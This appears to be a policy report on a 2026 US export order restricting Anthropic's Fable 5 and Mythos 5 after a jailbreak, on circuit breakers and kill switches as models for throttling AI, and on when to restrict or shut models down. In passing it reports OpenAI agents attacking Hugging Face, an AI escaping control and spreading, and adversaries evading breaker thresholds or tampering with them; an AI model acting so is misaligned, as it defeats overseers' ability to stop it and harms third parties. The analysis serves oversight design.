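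Errors in checking users' nationality would have been hard to avoid. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If 50 million foreign nationals had tried to use it and a check had wrongly passed 1 in 1,000 of them, 50,000 would have gained access. Anthropic faced criminal penalties for breaking the order, and a developer in that position has a strong reason to shut out everyone it is unsure about.

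With preparation, Anthropic could have kept a list of customers whose users were all confirmed to be US citizens or permanent residents, and cut off everybody else. The order gave it no time to build one.

Even if Anthropic had managed all this, the order would have addressed the danger poorly. An American criminal could still have used the jailbreak, and so could a foreign intelligence service with a stolen American account. The order singled out foreign nationals because export law applies to them, but the flaw in the safeguards was the same for every user.

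### What a narrower order could have said

Lutnick could have written the licence requirement in several other ways:

| Licence requirement | Who would lose access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Only for users in the countries named in the military intelligence rule | Users in those countries | Anthropic already blocked users in adversary countries; proxies and front companies |
| Lifted while Anthropic sends all software security requests to a weaker model | Nobody, but everyone loses one use of the model | Missed attacks; many blocked programmers |
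| For everyone except listed organisations and their staff | The public and unlisted organisations | Honest users lose the model; officials choose who keeps it |
| Only for transfers of the weights | Mainly foreign staff at Anthropic | No effect on the jailbreak |

If the jailbreak was the main concern, the second version fits it best. Anthropic could have applied the filter to every user without checking nationality, so the filter would also have stopped Americans from using the technique. A crude filter would probably have blocked a lot of ordinary coding, because Amazon's researchers had used requests that resembled routine repairs, but customers could still have used Fable 5 for everything else. Officials would have had to trust Anthropic's filters just after seeing a report of one failing.

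If the government feared that a foreign intelligence service would copy the model or use it in its work, a filter on security requests would not have been enough. A list of approved organisations would have addressed that fear more directly and let defenders of critical infrastructure keep using Mythos 5.

Any of these versions could also have included an expiry date and a test for lifting the restriction. Officials privately told Anthropic that they would lift the order once the company had dealt with their security concerns, according to Fortune (2026). For the longer term, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control based on technical thresholds, so every developer would know which models it covered.

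### The staged return

On 26 June Lutnick adopted something close to the third version, for Mythos 5 only. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), exempted the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), the list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Because the exemption covered foreign employees, Anthropic no longer had to check anyone's nationality, only which organisation an account belonged to.

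Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. It had a small number of known users, so officials could rely on who those users were. Fable 5 was open to the public, so they had to rely on its safeguards. If Lutnick had included the same exemption in his first letter, the listed organisations could have kept Mythos 5 during the two weeks in between. Foreign partners had to wait longer because the first stage of the return covered only US organisations. The EU had gained access to Mythos only that month, after weeks of talks, according to AFP's report in The Korea Times, *Anthropic cuts access to AI models over US 'national security' order* (2026).

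Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, after BIS evaluated the risks the two models "now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Anthropic had built the classifier that blocked Amazon's technique. It had also promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the specific terms of these promises are undisclosed. So outsiders cannot tell whether the classifier alone would have been enough, or whether the government mainly wanted the promises.

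Lutnick kept the right to require licences again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but he set no criteria for doing so and provided no hearing or appeal. The government also kept some informal influence. After the controls ended, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to its remaining partners, but it said it was still coordinating with the government on when to do so.

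Other developers noticed the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The executive order of 2 June had made government testing voluntary and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Kessler nevertheless told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. At the government's request, OpenAI had already limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, which it called a "short-term step".

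## Stock-market circuit breakers and trading kill switches as models for AI

On 12 June 2026, officials and Anthropic spent hours disagreeing about whether Fable 5 was dangerous enough to withdraw. Stock exchanges decide in advance when to intervene, using rules called circuit breakers that automatically pause or slow trading when prices move by a set amount. Nobody has to judge during a panic whether a fall is serious enough. Several researchers have proposed similar rules for AI.

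### How American markets halt trading

US stock exchanges halt trading when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls too far below its previous day's close. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), lists three thresholds. A fall of 7% stops trading in all stocks for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15. Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m. onward, because the market closes at 4 p.m. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the rest of the day.

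*Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes the steps in a market-wide trading halt. A central data processor receives a new index value every second and announces when the index crosses a threshold. Each exchange then halts trading in the stocks listed on it. When the pause ends, the exchange reopens each stock with an auction, which collects buy and sell orders and tries to match as many as possible at a single price.

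The exchanges needed several attempts to find suitable thresholds. They adopted the first in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in one day, and set them in points instead of percentages. As share prices rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage fall. In October 1997 a 350-point drop stopped trading when the Dow was down only 4.54%, a level reached on 11 earlier days since 1945. The exchanges then moved to thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%. These proved too high in the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when the Dow dropped about 9% and rebounded within minutes without triggering a halt. The present thresholds date from 2012.

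Individual stocks have their own circuit breakers. Trades can take place only within a band around the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 5% either way for some stocks and wider for others. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes while the rest of the market continues.

### Controls that brokers and trading firms run themselves

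SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, also requires brokers with direct access to a market to stop faulty orders before they reach an exchange. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that brokers' systems must reject orders that exceed a customer's credit limit, have an implausible price or size, or look like duplicates. Each broker chooses its own limits but must be able to justify them. The broker must also keep the financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot raise its own limit. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

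Article 12 of the EU's rules, in *Resilience of Trading Systems*, requires trading firms to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every market they use. Firms must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Kill functionality* (2017) clarifies that firms do not need a single button, but a single decision must be enough to withdraw all orders "or any subset of them". A firm can therefore stop one faulty algorithm and leave the others trading.

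| Control | What it measures | Who acts | How long it lasts | How trading resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | Fall in the S&P 500 since the previous close | Exchanges, automatically | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day at 20% | Auction in each stock |
| Single-stock band | Move away from the stock's recent average price | Exchanges, automatically | Five minutes | The exchange reopens the stock |
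| Broker's order check | Each order's size and price, and the customer's credit | The broker's software | Blocks only that order | The customer sends a corrected order |
| Kill function | Nothing fixed; the firm uses its judgement | The trading firm | As long as the firm chooses | The firm sends new orders |

Firms can have poor controls even when a rule requires them. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, describes firms with unreasonable limits and firms that let an exchange set their limits.

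### The four halts of March 2020

The present market-wide breaker has stopped trading on four days, all in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic.

| Date in 2020 | Index reached −7% | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., one second after opening | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

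The exchanges halted more than 9,000 stocks and funds each time, and every stock in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the pause. Prices became less volatile afterwards. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. But its members were exchanges and FINRA, advised by trading and investment firms, so they were judging their own rules. Volatility might also have fallen without the halts, and the group had no way to check.

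*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a stronger method, difference-in-differences, which compares the change around an event with the change in a comparison group. It found that the halts made prices more volatile just after trading resumed and widened the gap between buying and selling prices. But they also increased trading and encouraged investors to buy the stocks that had fallen most. On this evidence, the pauses helped mainly by giving buyers time to return.

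The exchanges coordinated the halts well but imperfectly, opening a shared phone line before each one. The Chicago futures exchange, which halted trading by hand, took about a minute to follow, and traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts during those delays. Options exchanges later cancelled about 5,000 trades that had gone through after the halts began.

### China's four-day experiment

China introduced a market-wide breaker on 1 January 2016, after a crash the previous summer. A 5% move in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5% by 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and by 1:33 p.m. the index was down 7%. On 7 January it fell 5% by 9:42 a.m. and 7% by 9:58 a.m., about a minute after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the breaker starting the next day.

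Many people blamed the "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt may sell early to avoid being trapped, making the halt more likely. Jian, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, using second-by-second prices of Chinese index futures (contracts whose value follows the index). They looked for jumps, which are sudden price changes too large to be ordinary volatility. They found 13 jumps in 2,700 minutes (0.48% of minutes) over the ten trading days before the breaker was introduced, and ten in 624 minutes (1.60%) while it was in effect.

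The team also found that jumps became more likely as the index approached the threshold, but saw no such pattern during a similar fall when China had no breaker. This suggests that the rise was not just the result of a worse week in January. Ordinary volatility did not increase near the threshold. The result supports a magnet effect, but ten jumps in four days is too small a sample to show how strong it was.

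China's thresholds were also unusually close together. After the first pause, a further fall of two percentage points would end trading for the day, compared with 13 points under the American rules. The American thresholds had also been too close in 1997, when the market hit the second one and closed for the day less than half an hour after trading resumed from the first halt.

### Whether traders rush to beat a halt

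Studies of other markets disagree. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modelled a market with and without a breaker and found that volatility rises sharply as prices near the threshold. Their analysis of real trading data supported the model. In *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, Clapham (2018) examined 3,271 short interruptions on two European markets and found that trading slowed as prices approached the threshold, whether or not the exchange had disclosed it.

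*The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, by Dong, Chen and colleagues, studied nine trading halts in six countries in March 2020. Price moves accelerated before the limit, but trading volume fell in most cases, which may mean that buyers held back rather than that sellers rushed to sell. The American index also came close to a threshold twice that month, falling 6.07% on 11 March and 12.18% on 16 March, but turned back before reaching it.

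One possible explanation is that traders mind a short pause much less than losing the rest of the day. If AI customers feel the same way, they would have little reason to rush before a developer slows their accounts for ten minutes, but they might start as many agents as they can if it plans to switch off tools for a week.

### A circuit breaker for safety alerts

An AI developer could tie restrictions to the number of safety alerts per million requests. In a hypothetical example, a model receives a million requests every ten minutes, and its safety classifier normally flags 100 of them. If there are 130 alerts in a ten-minute window, the system halves every account's rate limit. At 150, it also disables web access and code execution. At 200, it also pauses access for users who have not verified their identity.

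Suppose nothing is wrong and each alert arrives independently of the others. The number of alerts in a window then follows a Poisson distribution. If the average is λ, the chance of exactly *k* alerts is

*e*<sup>−λ</sup>λ<sup>*k*</sup> / *k*!

and the standard deviation, which measures the typical spread around the average, is √λ. Here λ is 100, so the standard deviation is 10. Adding the chances for every *k* from 130 upwards gives 0.23%. With 144 windows a day, the first threshold would produce a false alarm about once every three days.

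Real alerts come in bursts, such as when an attacker retries a blocked prompt, an app sends the same faulty request for many customers, or a disease outbreak leads thousands of people to ask about a virus. Suppose alerts arrive in groups of ten, averaging ten groups per window. The average is still 100 alerts, but the standard deviation rises to about 32, and false alarms become far more common.

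| Threshold | Response | False alarms, independent alerts | False alarms, alerts in groups of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | Halve rate limits | One every three days | 30 a day |
| 150 | Also disable tools | One every ten years | 12 a day |
| 200 | Also pause unverified users | Practically never | One every two days |

A developer that relied on the independent model would expect to pause unverified users almost never but would end up pausing them every other day. It should therefore set thresholds from its own past traffic. Counting each account only once per window would remove bursts caused by retries, but not those caused by news events.

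The threshold rate has to be higher when there are fewer requests. If traffic falls to 200,000 requests per window at night, the normal number of alerts is 20, and a threshold of 130 per million is only 26. Even if alerts were independent, about 11% of windows would reach 26 by chance.

Thresholds can also become outdated, as the Dow's did. If a classifier update like Anthropic's in August 2026 cut the normal number of alerts in the example from 100 to 15, an attack would have to add 115 alerts instead of 30 to reach the first threshold. The developer would need to recalculate its thresholds after every classifier update.

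Resuming service is harder than resuming trading in a stock market, because pausing unverified users will probably reduce alerts even if an attacker is waiting to return. Restoring access as soon as alerts drop below 200 could make the service switch on and off repeatedly. The developer could instead require alerts to stay below 110 for an hour, then readmit a tenth of the paused users and watch what happens. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a paper on AI trading systems, similarly recommends some resistance to brief spikes. It accepts a few false halts per calm hour in exchange for a fast response.

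Like a rate limit, this kind of circuit breaker works only for harms that grow with volume, because a single dangerous request adds at most one alert.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Stock-market circuit breakers rely on a public measure that everyone interprets the same way, such as a 7% fall in the S&P 500, but AI developers do not agree on what to measure. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two models released in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a long simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI rated the model's cyber capability "High" under a threshold it had set beforehand, and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same test in six of ten attempts, but this triggered no formal response because Anthropic had no cyber threshold. Anthropic restricted the model anyway, under Project Glasswing, so the missing threshold did not leave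 the public exposed. However, the restriction depended on Anthropic's judgement, and a circuit breaker is supposed to work without such judgement.

Even an agreed measure may be too imprecise to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which borrows ideas from bank supervision, scores a hypothetical model partly by its computing power and autonomy. The best estimate of the score, 3.15 × 10<sup>25</sup>, is below the top tier's threshold of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, but the cautious estimate, 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, is above it. The proposal uses the cautious estimate, which is safer but will sometimes restrict a model unnecessarily.

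Alert counts are also private, so outsiders could not check whether a breaker should have tripped. The counts are easy to manipulate too. Pushing the S&P 500 down by 7% would take an enormous amount of money, but in the worked example anyone could trip the third threshold by sending about 100 obviously dangerous prompts in ten minutes. A vandal or competitor could use this to shut out a developer's unverified customers. Counting accounts instead of alerts would make this harder, but networks that control thousands of fraudulent accounts could still do it.

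In a stock market, a halt on one exchange works because the others halt too. If one AI developer paused access for unverified users, they could move to a rival's model within minutes, and a gateway might switch them automatically. Abusers among them would then raise the rival's alert rate. Coordinating thresholds across developers would help, but a false alarm, whether accidental or deliberate, could then interrupt several services at once.

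The rules for brokers and trading firms suit AI better, because each firm can follow them without a shared measure or anyone else's cooperation. An AI version might require a developer to check every request before the model acts on it, trace each running job to a customer, and be able to stop any subset of jobs with one decision. The SEC's rule could also guide the treatment of companies that build on someone else's model. A broker can hand certain compliance checks to another broker that knows the final customer better, but it remains responsible if those checks fail. A developer could similarly let the travel company screen its own travellers while remaining responsible for the result.

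Like the trading kill function, these controls would not undo what an agent had already done.

### Proposals for AI circuit breakers

The proposals of 2025 and 2026 mostly concern groups of interacting AI agents, because these most resemble a market. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes agents trading services in a controlled online marketplace. Circuit breakers would respond to signs such as a sudden rise in transactions, one group of agents taking most of the resources, or agents creating new tools unusually fast. The response would begin with local measures, such as higher transaction costs or rate limits for particular agents, and could escalate to a pause on all non-essential activity. Normal operation would resume only after someone had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

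This design depends on somebody being able to observe the whole marketplace. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that when several organisations' agents share an environment, no single organisation can reach all of them. It proposes monitoring across marketplaces, with pauses or rate limits when agents' actions become dangerously correlated. It also suggests compulsory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction. A delay needs no threshold and produces no false alarms, but it also slows every honest transaction.

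*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) argues that automatic breakers suit accidental losses of control. For example, many agents might compete for electricity or money faster than people can intervene. Disconnecting the agents from each other would end the problem, much as a trading halt interrupts a chain of automatic selling. At a single facility, the breakers could include automatic kill switches, limits on how many decisions agents make without approval, and required human checks. Governments could prepare to disconnect parts of national networks or restrict computing power in an emergency.

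If an AI system is deliberately resisting control, Gruetzemacher recommends escalating steps that people authorise and keep in place until they have verified that the system is contained. An adversary can adapt to a fixed rule, for instance by staying just below the threshold. But an operator may not know at first whether an incident is accidental or deliberate. The operator could let the breaker act immediately in both cases and, until it knows the cause, require human approval to restore service.

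The proposal also requires breakers to fail safe, so that the AI system disconnects if the breaker fails or somebody tampers with it. Microsoft's content filter does the reverse and lets requests through when it fails. After a breaker trips, Gruetzemacher would restart systems in a limited "safe mode" until tests confirm that the cause is gone. The proposal generally rejects automatic triggers for the most drastic measures, such as cutting electricity over a wide area, because a false alarm could itself be catastrophic. It deliberately leaves out how to detect an incident, although a breaker depends on detection. The worked example suggests that detection may be the hardest part.

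Some proposals apply to a single model. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) describes a hypothetical system that blocks a model when its average toxicity score crosses a threshold, and restores the last version that passed its tests. A safety lead then has to approve the repair. This combination suits faults like GPT-4o's sycophancy, but only if the developer tests for them, and OpenAI's launch tests did not measure sycophancy.

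*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* warns against letting a language model decide when to trigger an emergency stop. One system it tested took over four minutes to reach a trading decision. The paper recommends a separate fast path with simple actions fixed in advance. When an agent's losses pass a limit, the fast path should halt the agent without selling its holdings, so that a false or manipulated alarm would cause a delay rather than a forced sale.

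In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), companies would also have to build the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. Officials would still decide case by case, so they and the developer could disagree for hours. But the developer could also connect the required throttle to an automatic threshold, so that the model slowed while the two sides argued.

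## Whether milder measures bring earlier action or delay shutdown

If officials could order a model throttled, as the AI Kill Switch Act proposes, they might act sooner, while still unsure how dangerous it was. O'Brien and colleagues proposed their range of measures in the hope of earlier action. But officials might also settle for slowing a model that they ought to shut down.

### Why regulators seldom use a drastic power

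Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued for graded sanctions in *The Benign Big Gun*, a chapter of their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. Some agencies can punish a company only by suspending or revoking its licence. Taking a television station off the air is so drastic that the public would accept it only for an extraordinary offence, so the station has little reason to fear the threat. A very strict law can therefore lead to weak regulation. Ayres and Braithwaite see the same pattern in criminal courts, where juries that consider the death penalty excessive for rape refuse to convict.

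Their alternative is an "enforcement pyramid". The regulator starts with persuasion and moves on to a warning letter, a fine, criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown and finally the loss of the licence, going up a step each time the company fails to comply. Most cases end near the bottom. A company can often save money by negotiating instead of complying, but the pyramid discourages this kind of stalling because the penalty grows in the meantime.

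According to the theory, persuasion works best when the regulator can ultimately close the business. Ayres and Braithwaite cite research on 96 Australian agencies, which found a group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. For example, the central bank could take over other banks, and the broadcasting regulator could revoke licences. The data could not show how well these agencies achieved their goals, so the research shows only that agencies with great powers can use gentle methods. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act provide only for fines, so they lack the more severe sanctions that the theory calls for.

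The theory is about companies, which can change their behaviour to avoid a penalty, so it applies fairly directly to a regulator dealing with a developer. It applies less well to a developer dealing with its own model, because a filter or rate limit has to prevent harm rather than deter it. Ayres and Braithwaite recognise that some businesses ignore penalties, and for these they recommend measures that take away the ability to do harm, such as revoking a licence.

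### How a mild measure can delay a shutdown

Braithwaite's later summary, *Responsive regulation*, describes a presumption in favour of trying the lower steps until they fail. This is often sensible, because an inspector can see that a warning has not worked and then impose a fine. But if a model could help somebody build a biological weapon, the first sign that a restriction had failed might be an attack. Baldwin and Black (2007) object in *Really Responsive Regulation* that the pyramid and similar approaches offer little guidance on detecting non-compliance. Officials who cannot tell whether a restriction is working do not know when to take the next step.

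*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises an early version of OpenAI's safety rules, under which the company would stop developing a model once it reached a "critical" level of risk. The essay argues that the company has already created a critical risk by then. It suggests forbidding any development that could plausibly cross the threshold, and reverting to an earlier version if a model crosses it anyway. Step-by-step restrictions on a deployed model have a similar weakness, because the public can keep using the model while one step after another proves inadequate.

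A company can also treat its safeguards as a reason not to stop. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training. Days earlier, Anthropic had argued that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic may have been right, but its argument depends on the company judging its own safeguards accurately.

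O'Brien and colleagues expect customers to depend more on AI models as more of them adopt the models and use them for more sensitive work. An operator that keeps a restricted model in service may therefore find it harder to shut the model down later.

Delaying shutdown can also let the danger grow. Gruetzemacher describes a short period just after a capable AI system escapes human control, when it still relies on computers that people can identify. If the operator spent that period on milder measures, the system might spread to other machines before the operator tried anything stronger.

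### A worked example

Suppose a developer has to decide what to do about a deployed model that might be dangerous. If it is dangerous and nobody restricts it, it will cause 100 units of harm. Shutting it down prevents all of the harm but costs 40, even if the model turns out to be safe. A restriction costs 5, and the developer expects it to prevent 60% of the harm. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected total costs are:

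- no action: 100*p*
- restriction: 5 + 40*p*
- shutdown: 40

The expected loss is 100*p* from doing nothing, 5 + 40*p* from restricting the model, and 40 from shutting it down. If shutdown is the only alternative to doing nothing, it has the lower expected loss when *p* is above 40%. If the developer can also restrict the model, restriction has a lower expected loss than doing nothing when *p* is above 8.3%, and shutdown has a lower expected loss than restriction only when *p* is above 87.5%. The milder option therefore brings earlier action and also delays shutdown.

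The delay is justified if the restriction works as expected. At a 60% probability of danger, restricting the model has an expected cost of 29, compared with 40 for shutting it down. But suppose the restriction actually prevents only 20% of the harm, so that its expected cost is 5 + 80*p*, while the developer still believes it prevents 60%. The table shows the expected cost of the developer's choice in each situation.

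| Probability of danger | Shutdown is the only option | Restriction available and prevents 60% | Restriction available but prevents only 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 (no action) | 9 (restriction) | 13 (restriction) |
| 30% | 30 (no action) | 17 (restriction) | 29 (restriction) |
| 60% | 40 (shutdown) | 29 (restriction) | 53 (restriction) |
| 90% | 40 (shutdown) | 40 (shutdown) | 40 (shutdown) |

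At a probability of 60%, the developer expects a loss of 29 from the restriction but actually faces a loss of 53. It would have done better without that option, because it would have shut the model down at a loss of 40. The restriction would have to prevent at least 42% of the harm to be better than shutdown at that probability.

A developer could easily make this kind of error. Suppose its classifier blocks 99% of attacks that use one technique, and the developer believes this technique accounts for 60% of the harm. If the technique really accounts for only 20%, the classifier prevents about 20% of the harm, even though the 99% figure is correct.

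The example shows that a milder option can make things worse when the developer overestimates how effective it is. A developer that knew the true figure of 20% would restrict the model only when *p* was between 25% and about 44%, and would shut it down above that. Having the extra option could never leave that developer worse off, because it could always ignore the option.

The size of the loss depends on which probabilities are most common. If every value of *p* were equally likely, the average cost would be 32 with shutdown alone, about 24 with a restriction that worked as expected, and about 40 with one whose effectiveness was overestimated. If most alarms involved a probability of around 30%, even the overestimated restriction would help slightly.

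The example also assumes that the developer counts all of the harm, including harm to people who are not its customers. A developer that counted only half would never shut the model down if it could restrict it instead. Even if it were certain of the danger, it would expect a loss of 25 (5 + 20) from the restriction, compared with 40 from shutdown. If shutdown were the only option, it would shut the model down once it thought the probability of danger was above 80%.

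The costs are also assumptions, and real costs can change. If customers' growing dependence raised the cost of shutdown from 40 to just over 45, the developer would prefer the restriction even if it were certain the model was dangerous. A larger possible harm favors shutdown. With a possible harm of 10,000 and the original costs, the developer should shut the model down whenever *p* is above about 0.9%, even if the restriction does prevent 60% of the harm. A real shutdown might not prevent all of the harm, because users could switch to a competitor's model or thieves could already have the weights.

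### Time limits, tests and cheaper shutdowns

A time limit reduces the loss from relying on a restriction that does not work. Suppose the costs and harm in the example build up evenly over 100 days, and the probability of danger is 60%. The developer restricts the model for ten days, finds that the restriction prevents only 20% of the harm, and then shuts the model down. The total is 41.3 (5.3 for the first ten days and 36 for the rest). That is 1.3 more than with an immediate shutdown, compared with 13 more if the developer had never checked.

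If a restriction lapsed when its time limit expired, the model would go back to running without it. A safer rule would shut the model down at that point unless somebody showed that the restriction worked, though this would sometimes stop a safe model because the evidence was not ready. The person who approves an extension should not be responsible for the model's revenue, or extensions could become routine. A time limit also does little good if one dangerous answer on the first day could cause most of the harm.

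Testing the restriction before relying on it could avoid the error. Suppose the developer thinks the restriction is equally likely to prevent 60% or 20% of the harm. At a 60% probability of danger, the restriction has an expected loss of 41, slightly more than the 40 for shutdown. If a quick test could reveal the true figure, the developer would restrict the model half the time, with an expected loss of 29, and shut it down the other half, with a loss of 40. The average would be 34.5, so the test would be worth running if it added less than 5.5 to the loss.

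Outside testers are more likely to find weaknesses the developer would prefer not to see. They also need to try techniques the developer did not use to build the restriction. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them independently. The promise does not cover what would happen to the model if a safeguard failed the test.

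Developers can also reduce the losses that shutdown causes. O'Brien and colleagues recommend working out refunds before an incident and adding exceptions to contracts that guarantee customers a minimum level of service, so that developers are not under contractual pressure to restore a dangerous model. If such preparations and good backup systems cut the loss from shutdown in the example from 40 to 20, the developer would shut the model down when the probability exceeded 37.5%, instead of 87.5%. It would still have the milder option, and it would stop the model at a lower probability than it originally would have with shutdown alone.

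### Scales for judging severity

A severity scale can link the seriousness of a problem to a response before anybody has to decide under pressure. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed one for jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can do.
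- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little skill and effort an attacker needs to use it.
- **Discoverability:** how easily other people can learn the technique.

With these criteria, Anthropic and the government would have had the same questions to discuss in June, but they might still have disagreed on the answers. Anthropic would probably have scored the capability gain as low, while officials were worried about the model's wider capabilities.

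Anthropic has not explained how it would combine the scores. Suppose each criterion has a score from 1 to 4. A jailbreak that made one catastrophic attack easy, but few people could find, might score 4, 1, 4 and 1. Its average of 2.5 would look moderate, although one successful attack could cause a catastrophe. If somebody posted the technique online, its discoverability score could rise to 4 within hours, so scores would need regular review.

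The scale's response plan is also incomplete. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirms the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. The proposal sets no deadline for the mitigations to work and does not mention shutting the model down if they fail. Anthropic calls the scale a work in progress, so a later version could add a deadline and a shutdown provision.

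Gruetzemacher's scale is for losing control of an AI system, and has three classes:

| Class | What the incident justifies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local measures, affecting at most one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating a system, an automatic kill switch |
| 1 | Significant limits on critical infrastructure | Shutting down computing clusters, cutting network connections |
| 2 | Emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Cutting electricity or industrial production over a wide area |

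This scale does not help much in choosing between restricting a model and shutting it down. A developer can usually slow or stop its own model without disrupting any infrastructure, so both measures would normally fall into Class 0. The classes are also partly circular, because Gruetzemacher defines them by the response an incident warrants, so an official would need to know the right response before choosing the class.

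The scale is more useful for deciding who should have authority, because each step up requires approval at a higher level.

### Escalation rules in developers' frameworks

Most large developers have published some conditions for stopping. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares 12 companies' policies. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. The conditions generally apply when a model becomes dangerously capable before the company has adequate safeguards. Meta, for example, promises to stop developing a model that reaches its critical threshold if the company cannot mitigate the risk.

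Under rules like these, a company no longer has to stop once it considers a safeguard adequate. That is reasonable if the safeguard works, but the company itself usually judges whether it does. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a model with Critical capabilities until it has specified suitable safeguards and security standards. In July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that the company might already have passed this threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that its Astra model might have Critical cyber capabilities.

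According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then continued some training and evaluation of Astra under stricter security but kept many other jobs on hold. For two weeks, it also paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release, and it postponed its largest planned training run. These partial measures may have complied with the framework, because OpenAI had only preliminary evidence about Astra and the rule allows work to resume once the company has set suitable standards. But since the rule can lead to either a full or a partial halt, it does not determine in advance which one the company will choose.

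OpenAI's announcement included one clear escalation rule for its research. When its monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary and alerts the safety, security and research teams, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A similar rule for a deployed model would need a higher threshold or a default milder than pausing, since false alarms would interrupt customers.

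OpenAI has published less about how it escalates incidents involving deployed models. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an internal plan for judging an incident's severity and responding to it, but does not list the severity levels or the response to each. The framework also requires staff to record the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a model's risks would no longer hold. OpenAI could turn these conditions into triggers by naming the restriction or shutdown that would follow each one.

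A more recent OpenAI proposal called for shared rules requiring every developer to show that it had adequate safeguards before moving past each new threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company did not specify the exact threshold or how to pass the first check.

### OpenAI's 35-second halt

Once somebody has decided to stop a model, the developer needs a reliable way to do it. In November 2026 OpenAI described a central system for stopping jobs in its research infrastructure. The system covers research uses of the company's models, such as training, evaluation and data processing. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

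凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes how OpenAI halts a training job. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in training and, depending on the risk, can raise an alert or pause the job directly. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identification number to Control Room. The next time the job tries to run the model, the server checks whether it still has permission and refuses if it does not. The halt can take up to 35 seconds because permissions are cached, which is also why a revoked API key can keep working for a while. OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate.

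If Control Room fails, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse all the requests it covers until it is working again. This prevents a fault from leaving a dangerous job running, but one fault could also interrupt a lot of research. The halt stops the model from producing more output, but it may not stop a program the model has already started on another machine.

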